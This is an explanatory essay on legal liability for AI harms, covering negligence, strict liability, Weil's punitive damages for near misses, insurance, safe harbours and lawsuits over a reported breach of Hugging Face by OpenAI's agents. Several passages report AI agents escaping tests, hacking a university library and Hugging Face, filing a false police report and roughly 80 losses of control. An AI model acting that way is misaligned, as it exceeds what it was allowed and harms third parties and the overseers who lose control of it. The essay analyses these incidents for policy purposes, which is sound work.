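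In a negligence case, someone harmed by AI may be unable to name the safeguard that the company should have used, because researchers do not yet know how to make advanced models reliably safe. A developer might take every known precaution and still release something dangerous. Courts also tend to ask whether a company carried out an activity carefully, and rarely whether it should have done it at all. Under strict liability, a company that expects a model to earn $30 million and cause $50 million of harm would save money by not releasing it, even if its testing was excellent.

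Courts might not accept the comparison with dynamite. They usually ask whether an activity stays highly dangerous despite reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. More than a billion people use AI, but very few companies train frontier models, so whether the activity is uncommon depends on how a court defines it. Strict liability could also keep useful models off the market, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but could not charge for all the benefits, such as medical discoveries that other companies turn into products.

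### When the company cannot pay

Both rules deter a company much less if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. If courts value each death at $10 million, the harm is $1 trillion. A $40 million safeguard that halves the chance would prevent $50 million of expected harm. The safeguard is worth buying, but the company compares its cost with the company's own expected saving rather than with the total harm prevented.

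| Most the company can pay | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $2.5 million | $5 million | No |
| $500 billion | $25 million | $50 million | Only under negligence |
| $1 trillion | $50 million | $100 million | Yes |

The safeguard saves the company more under negligence because a careful company owes nothing if a disaster happens. Under strict liability, it would still have to pay, though half as often. Shavell likewise found that negligence can motivate some companies that are too poor for strict liability to deter fully. This weakens the case for strict liability, but only if the court can identify the missing safeguard.

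In Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance coverage, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs, who sued five AI companies in November, say Anthropic told investors that month that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

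### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024) proposed making AI companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of an uninsurable one, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the company took. Filan (2024) interviewed him about the idea at length in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

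In the example above, the expected harm from the disaster is $100 million. A company that can pay at most $50 billion expects to pay only $5 million of that, so other people bear the other $95 million. Suppose the same weakness also creates a one-in-ten chance of a minor incident that does $10 million of damage. To make the company bear that $95 million too, a court would need to charge it ten times as much, $950 million, whenever the minor incident happened, on top of the $10 million in compensation.

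The company's total expected bill would then be $101 million, which equals the expected harm from the disaster and the minor incident together. If the $40 million safeguard halved the chance of both, it would cut that bill by about $50 million, so the company would buy it.

In Weil's scheme, a court would award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to reduce the harm that occurred would also have reduced the risk of a much larger one. A libel invented by a chatbot is weak evidence about the danger of a pandemic, but an agent that escapes from a test and steals files may reveal a failure of control that would be far worse in a more capable model.

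This condition partly answers readers who feared that companies would suppress the warning signs without reducing the underlying danger. For example, a developer could train its agents to avoid only the few kinds of misbehavior that lead to lawsuits. Weil agrees that this could be a problem, and wants the formula to give a lot of weight to how closely the small harm is correlated with the catastrophic risk.

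The remedy is logical but hard to apply. One attraction of strict liability is that a court can decide who pays without knowing the probability of a disaster, but it would need that probability to calculate punitive damages with Weil's formula. If the chance of disaster in the example were one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the punitive award would fall from $950 million to $95 million. A jury would have to choose between such figures with no past disasters on which to base an estimate.

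American law would also have to change. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 95 times the compensation. A statute that set out the formula would address one of the Court's concerns by giving companies fair warning, but it might not survive a challenge.

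Weil accepts that the scheme can deter a large disaster only if smaller, more likely ones come with it. Loss of control over agents seems to meet this condition. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs list several incidents of this kind, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. An engineered pandemic, however, might come with no warning. Weil also concedes, in an essay for the research institute LawAI, that courts could not sensibly make one developer pay for the harm that follows when its progress pushes rivals to move faster and be less careful.

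### Did the model make the difference?

Even under strict liability, a victim must prove that the company's model caused the harm. In an ordinary civil case, the victim must show that this is more likely than not. Suppose 10 per cent of would-be attackers could make a biological weapon with only the internet, and 25 per cent could with a model's help. Of every 25 who succeed with the model, ten would have succeeded without it and 15, or 60 per cent, would not. A victim of one of these attacks could therefore probably prove that the model caused the harm.

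If the model raised the success rate only to 18 per cent, eight of every 18 successful attacks, or 44 per cent, would have failed without it. Without other evidence, every victim would then lose, and the company would pay nothing even though its model had nearly doubled the danger. Records of what the attacker asked the model could settle an individual case, but the company usually holds those. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), an American government study, found that people harmed by AI may not know that a system was involved. It suggested that audits and disclosure could help them make their case.

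The company can also blame the user. Anthropic told NTIA's inquiry that holding developers solely responsible for all potential harms "could hinder progress in AI", and Salesforce argued that its customers decide how to use its tools. A business that connects a general-purpose model to its own payment system may indeed be the only one able to prevent certain mistakes. But when a malicious user has no money, exempting the developer leaves the victim with nobody who can pay damages, and removes the developer's incentive to make misuse harder. Kierans and colleagues prefer the rule for nuclear operators, under which an operator with inadequate security remains liable for harm that outsiders cause.

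Courts are slow as well. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, and a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. Exxon appealed for years, and in 2008 the Supreme Court limited the award to about $500 million. A lawsuit can deter a company before it ends, because executives anticipate the damages, but delay weakens this effect. A company that discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year would treat a $1 billion bill due in ten years as about $386 million today. An AI company that expects to transform the economy within five years may discount that bill much more heavily.

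Strict liability might be hardest on small developers and on those that publish their models' weights. Developers that publish weights cannot monitor or update downloaded copies, and they earn little or nothing from their use. Weil's framework partly addresses this objection. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk at which he would propose insurance requirements that scale with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, so a small company with a harmless model would need little cover. A university group that released a very capable model might still find cover unaffordable. That could be the right result if the model is dangerous, but insurers might also charge a high price because they do not understand the risk.

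### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

July's break-in at Hugging Face is close to the kind of near miss that Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by the time others began to sue. This exposes a weakness in his proposal, since a court can award punitive damages only if somebody sues. A large potential award would give victims more reason to sue, but the company could still settle with them privately.

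Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, accusing the company of breaking California's computer crime law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST must first show that it was itself injured, and it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). A court may decide that this is not enough of an injury. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

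| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main claims | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | September | Unauthorised access to computers, brought under unfair competition law | An injunction and legal fees |
| California | November | Public nuisance and unfair competition | An injunction, repayment of gains and penalties |
| Florida | June | Deceptive practices and public nuisance | An end to the practices, and personal liability for Sam Altman |
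| Four advocacy groups, against five AI companies | November | Unfair competition | An injunction |

California's suit poses the greater threat to OpenAI over the intrusion. State officials have legal powers to investigate, and the California Attorney General argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state seeks $2,500 per violation. If each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000. But California courts can count each person a company misled as a separate violation, so the maximum would be $2.5 billion if OpenAI had misled a million people. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer faces.

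More states may follow. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman in August telling OpenAI to keep all material related to the intrusion.

Florida's case against OpenAI began with ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state is also suing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. This matters for deterrence because a personal judgment may deter a chief executive more than a judgment against the company, which can treat it as a business cost. In late September, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, which would in effect set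 up a regulator for one company if the judge agreed.

### Deaths linked to chatbots and their users

The chatbot death cases are testing a more conventional use of liability. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports the allegation that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, and that the attorney general was encouraged by steps OpenAI had taken since the suit. In a Florida case over another teenager's death, a federal judge let product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Causation is much easier to argue in such cases than after a pandemic, because there is an identifiable victim and a written record of the conversations.

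Other plaintiffs want to hold OpenAI liable for harm its users did to third parties. British Columbia has sued the company and Altman over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that OpenAI could have prevented it by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. In another case, a woman who says a ChatGPT user threatened her life alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated his account and that employees then restored it. If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

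### New liability laws

Since January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, as the law firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy (2026) explains. The defendant can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. LASST relies on this section to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents.

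Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, is closer to Weil's approach. It would make developers liable to people who were not using a model if the model did something that would be negligent or criminal if a human did it, even if the developer had been careful.

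The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. That law would have helped victims get evidence from companies and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers victims some of the same help. It covers products, including AI and other software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective but does not have to prove carelessness. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

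Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, damage to their private property or loss of non-professional data. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, which eases the burden on hobbyists and universities. Hugging Face could not use a law like this against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company and the models that attacked it were still in testing.

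### If a DNA company fills the wrong order

If someone used mail-order DNA in an attack, the attacker would be liable first, but probably could not pay. Victims might then sue the company that sold the DNA. Product liability would be a poor fit, since DNA that exactly matches the customer's order is not defective in the usual sense. The victims would have to argue that the seller was negligent because it did not check the order or the customer properly.

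American courts have been reluctant to hold suppliers of ordinary materials liable for terrorism. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued companies that had made the type of fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), holding that the bombers' crime was the legal cause of the deaths and that the makers could not have foreseen it. A DNA company would have more trouble with that defence, because governments have warned the industry about this kind of misuse and the leading companies screen orders to prevent it. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company also could not excuse its failure to screen by showing that many of its rivals did not screen either.

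Causation could still defeat the claim. Esvelt's team bought its fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 companies. If an attacker did the same, each supplier could argue that its piece was harmless and that the attacker could have bought it elsewhere. Order records would help investigators trace the DNA, but they would also make the companies that keep them easier to sue than rivals that keep none.

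A small supplier would have little financial reason to screen orders even if it were certain to lose in court. Suppose one order in a billion is used to start a pandemic that does $1 trillion of harm, and screening costs $2 an order and would stop half of these attacks. Screening an order would then prevent $500 of expected harm, so failing to screen would clearly be negligent under the Hand formula. But if the company has only $20 million to lose, its expected liability without screening is two cents an order. A supplier that fills 100,000 orders a year would have to spend $200,000 on screening, while its expected liability without screening would be only $2,000.

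In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt proposed combining universal screening with liability and insurance for catastrophic outcomes. The Cotton and Klobuchar bill relies on fines of up to $750,000 for a company, which could apply even if nobody had misused the DNA. If random test orders led to the maximum fine even one year in three, the small supplier would expect to pay $250,000 a year for not screening, so it would save money by spending the $200,000 on screening.

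## Can insurance and safe harbours tie audits to liability?

An audit can find a danger before it causes harm, but a company that does badly in one may face no penalty. Lawsuits can make companies pay for harm only after it happens, often years later. There are two main ways to link audits to liability. If a company passes an audit, insurers could charge it less for liability cover, or the law could give it a safe harbour, which protects it from some or all liability.

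### How insurance can reward safeguards

The developer in the earlier example has hacking agents with a one-in-twenty chance each year of doing $100 million of damage to another company. An insurer that covers this damage expects to pay out $5 million a year. If it adds a fifth for its own costs and profit, the premium is $6 million. Full monitoring would cut the chance to one in a hundred and the premium to $1.2 million. By spending $2 million on monitoring, the developer would save $4.8 million a year in premiums, starting with its next bill, even if nobody ever sued.

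An insurer that offers a discount for monitoring has to check that it works, because the developer could take the discount and then switch the monitoring off. The insurer can inspect the developer, require an audit, or write an exclusion into the policy so that it doesn't pay for losses that happen while the monitoring is off. Miles Brundage, who founded the auditing institute AVERI, told Fortune (2026) that insurers might require audits before covering the leading AI companies or the businesses that depend on their models. An insurer has a better reason than a developer to hire a strict auditor, because it pays for whatever the auditor misses. But insurers compete for customers, and a developer could look for one with looser requirements.

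### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Catastrophic or widespread harm from AI is harder to insure than car accidents. Motor insurers set premiums using claims from millions of drivers, but no insurer has claims records for pandemics started with an AI model's help. If one expert put the yearly chance of such a pandemic at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100,000, the fair premiums implied by their estimates would differ a hundredfold. Car accidents are also mostly independent of each other, so a motor insurer's total claims don't vary much from year to year, whereas a flaw in one popular AI model could cause thousands of losses on the same day.

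Policy limits weaken the incentive further by leaving the insurer in much the same position as a judgment-proof developer. The earlier $40 million safeguard halves a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the safeguard saves the insurer only $50,000 on average, so the insurer cannot offer a discount anywhere near $40 million.

### The nuclear precedent

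American utilities faced this problem in the 1950s, when nobody could say what a reactor accident might cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and ensured that money would be available up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current layers of coverage for a large reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides |
|---|---|---|
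| Primary insurance | Private insurers, for the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared payments after an accident | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first three layers total about $16.3 billion. The owners pay into the shared layer only after an accident has used up the primary insurance. They then pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. After a severe release of radiation, the owner of the reactor must also give up most of its legal defences.

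According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the primary cover for a single-reactor site cost about $1.1 million on average in 2025. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has yet required money from the shared layer.

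Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because it spares the nuclear industry the full cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims can count on the money and get it sooner than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

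The scheme is better at compensating victims than at deterring carelessness. If one reactor did $15.5 billion of damage, its owner would pay $158 million towards the shared layer, about 1 per cent of the total. Every other reactor's owner would pay the same, however safe its plant. Sharing the bill gives owners a reason to watch each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute's grades also affect the price of a separate policy that covers stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant. Federal rules require owners to buy at least $1.06 billion of this cover per site.

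AI developers would struggle to copy the shared layer because there are so few of them. The six companies that signed the White House accord would each have to pledge $2.5 billion to raise $15 billion, which would cover 1.5 per cent of a $1 trillion disaster.

### Exclusions and new policies for AI

Some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. In 2025 AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a faulty AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at once.

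Ordinary American insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but the owner of a nuclear plant must buy a separate policy that covers them. AI developers have no such duty, so an AI exclusion may leave victims with no insurer to pay them.

Other firms sell cover that depends on testing. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses when an AI product performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance with audits against a safety standard it wrote for AI agents. These policies are aimed at fairly ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving customers false information. They should produce useful claims records for small accidents, but those records will be of little help in estimating the risk of a pandemic.

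An insurer also has no influence over a developer that buys no cover, so some researchers want to make insurance compulsory. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed a version of the nuclear scheme, with compulsory insurance and strict but limited liability for AI catastrophes. For losses beyond any private insurer's means, Trout suggested that the government provide the cover and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of its risk. The fee would restore the incentive that policy limits remove. Like Weil's punitive damages, though, it would depend heavily on how likely the experts thought a disaster was.

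### Ball's proposal for private governance

A safe harbour reduces the liability that a company would otherwise insure. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join. If a body found that a developer met a heightened standard of care, victims could no longer sue that developer in tort for what customers did with its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

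Ball's case rests partly on the faults of tort law. Only about half the money that defendants pay reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Few cases get to trial, so courts set few precedents. In the 1980s, unpredictable judgments made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for vaccine makers, day-care centres and many others.

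Ball also compares AI with the telephone and electricity networks, whose owners are not liable for crimes their customers commit. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and block harmful answers when the model fails to refuse, while a phone company has much less control over what callers say. Protection from misuse claims would remove a reason to improve those safeguards. Ball acknowledges that the government regulates many of these older industries heavily, so their protection came with obligations.

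Ball thinks a developer should probably remain liable if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people, so the liability protection would be unlikely to cover an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion. Plaintiffs could also still bring claims under civil rights and consumer protection law.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

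The March 2025 version of the bill went further than Ball's proposal. If a certified AI product injured somebody or damaged property, certification would be a complete defence unless the defendant had acted intentionally. Businesses that used the product could rely on this defence, as could its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system, puts it on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree, both opposed the bill.

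In April 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, agreed to replace the bill's immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care, under which a court would assume the developer had been careful unless shown evidence otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a history of the bill's versions, shows that later drafts dropped the presumption too.

The law the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains no liability shield. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The Consumer Attorneys had pointed out that courts could already consider such evidence. A good audit can therefore help a developer in court, but a victim can still argue that the auditor missed the problem. Companies do not have to hire a verifier, and a state agency has until January 2028 to decide how it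 will choose and discipline verifiers.

### The Illinois bill

Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have required much less of developers. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, including harm from biological and nuclear weapons. A careless developer that had published both documents might therefore have been exempt from liability for harms above these thresholds but still liable for smaller ones.

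The bill offered a safe harbour from liability without requiring an audit, and had no means of enforcing the safety plans. OpenAI backed it. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and Gabriel Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible". In May, *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quoted testimony by OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer that the company did not support the safe harbour and had backed the bill for its other provisions. Her testimony is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier praise for the bill's approach, but it left the safe harbour without its best-known supporter.

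SB 3444 was still in committee at the end of March, according to the Illinois General Assembly. In July the state enacted SB 315 instead, which requires audits and offers no such shield. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

### When is a shield worth its price?

Suppose customers' misuse of a model would cause $100 million of harm a year to third parties. One safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $40 million of the harm. Another costs $6 million and prevents a further $20 million. Certification costs $1 million, and a certified developer owes victims nothing. A strict verifier requires both safeguards, and a lenient one requires neither.

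The result depends on the share of the harm that courts would otherwise make the developer pay for. That share may be small, because many victims cannot prove that they would not have been harmed without the model. All sums below are in millions of dollars a year.

| Share of harm the developer would pay for | Verifier | Harm without the shield | Harm with the shield on offer | Victims' unpaid losses, without and with it |
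|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Strict | 100 | 100; the developer declines | 96 and 96 |
| 20% | Strict | 60 | 40 | 48 and 40 |
| 60% | Strict | 40 | 40 | 16 and 40 |
| 20% | Lenient | 60 | 100 | 48 and 100 |

At 20 per cent, liability alone leads the developer to buy the cheaper safeguard, which costs $2 million and saves it $8 million in damages. It doesn't buy the more expensive one, which would save it only $4 million. It still expects to pay $12 million in damages, which brings its total cost to $14 million. Certification with both safeguards costs $9 million, so the developer accepts the exchange and the public is safer.

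At 4 per cent, the developer expects to pay only $4 million if it does nothing, so it has no reason to spend $9 million to avoid lawsuits. At 60 per cent, it would buy both safeguards anyway, so the shield only takes away the victims' compensation. With these figures, a voluntary shield reduces harm only if the share is between about 12 and 30 per cent, where liability is strong enough for the developer to want protection but too weak to make it buy all the useful safeguards without the shield.

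A law that required both safeguards would also cut the harm to $40 million, and victims could still sue. The shield is therefore mainly useful where legislators cannot pass such a law or do not know which safeguards to require. Illinois has shown that a state can require audits without offering immunity, although its auditors will not be able to demand stronger safeguards than the law and the developer's own framework require.

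### Keeping verifiers strict

In the example, a lenient verifier leaves the public much worse off than having no scheme. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought verifiers competing for clients would lower their standards, as auditors may when the companies they check can replace them. Under the 2025 bill, the only penalty a verifier faced was losing its designation.

A rebuttable presumption limits the harm. Suppose it halves the share of the harm that the developer pays for, from 20 to 10 per cent. With a lenient verifier, the developer would still buy the cheaper safeguard because it would save $4 million in damages, so the harm would stay at $60 million instead of rising to $100 million. With a strict verifier, certification and the remaining damages would cost the developer $13 million, less than the $14 million cost of not joining, so it would join and the harm would fall to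 $40 million. But it is hard to make the presumption worth having, because victims who allege negligence must already prove carelessness. The presumption in SB 813 could also have been rebutted by any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

Revocable licences are another safeguard. Under the signed law, the agency's procedures must address conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. But Fathom estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organisations could do the work, and officials may hesitate to remove one of so few. Revocation would be more effective if every developer that a disqualified verifier had certified also lost its legal protection, because developers would then have a reason to avoid lenient verifiers. Opponents of the 2025 bill feared that a developer would keep its legal protection while the state was still trying to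 remove its verifier.

The signed law lets verifiers take payment from the companies they assess but bars payment that depends on the result. Anthropic went further in a June 2026 policy framework, suggesting government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

Verifiers could also be liable for their own mistakes. Four industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, told legislators that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. There is some precedent in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), in which a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval had helped persuade her to buy them. But someone harmed by another person's use of an AI model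 will probably never have seen the developer's certificate, so they would have to argue instead that the verifier's carelessness made the harm more likely.

Verifiers are usually much poorer than the companies they check, so the threat of liability for a catastrophe would hardly deter them from carelessness. If a verifier has $10 million to lose and a careless certificate adds a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, its expected loss from issuing that certificate is $1,000. Compulsory insurance for verifiers would raise that figure, but it might drive out small non-profit groups such as METR. A fine for each certificate that fails an official re-check would deter carelessness more reliably, because the state could impose it before anyone is hurt.
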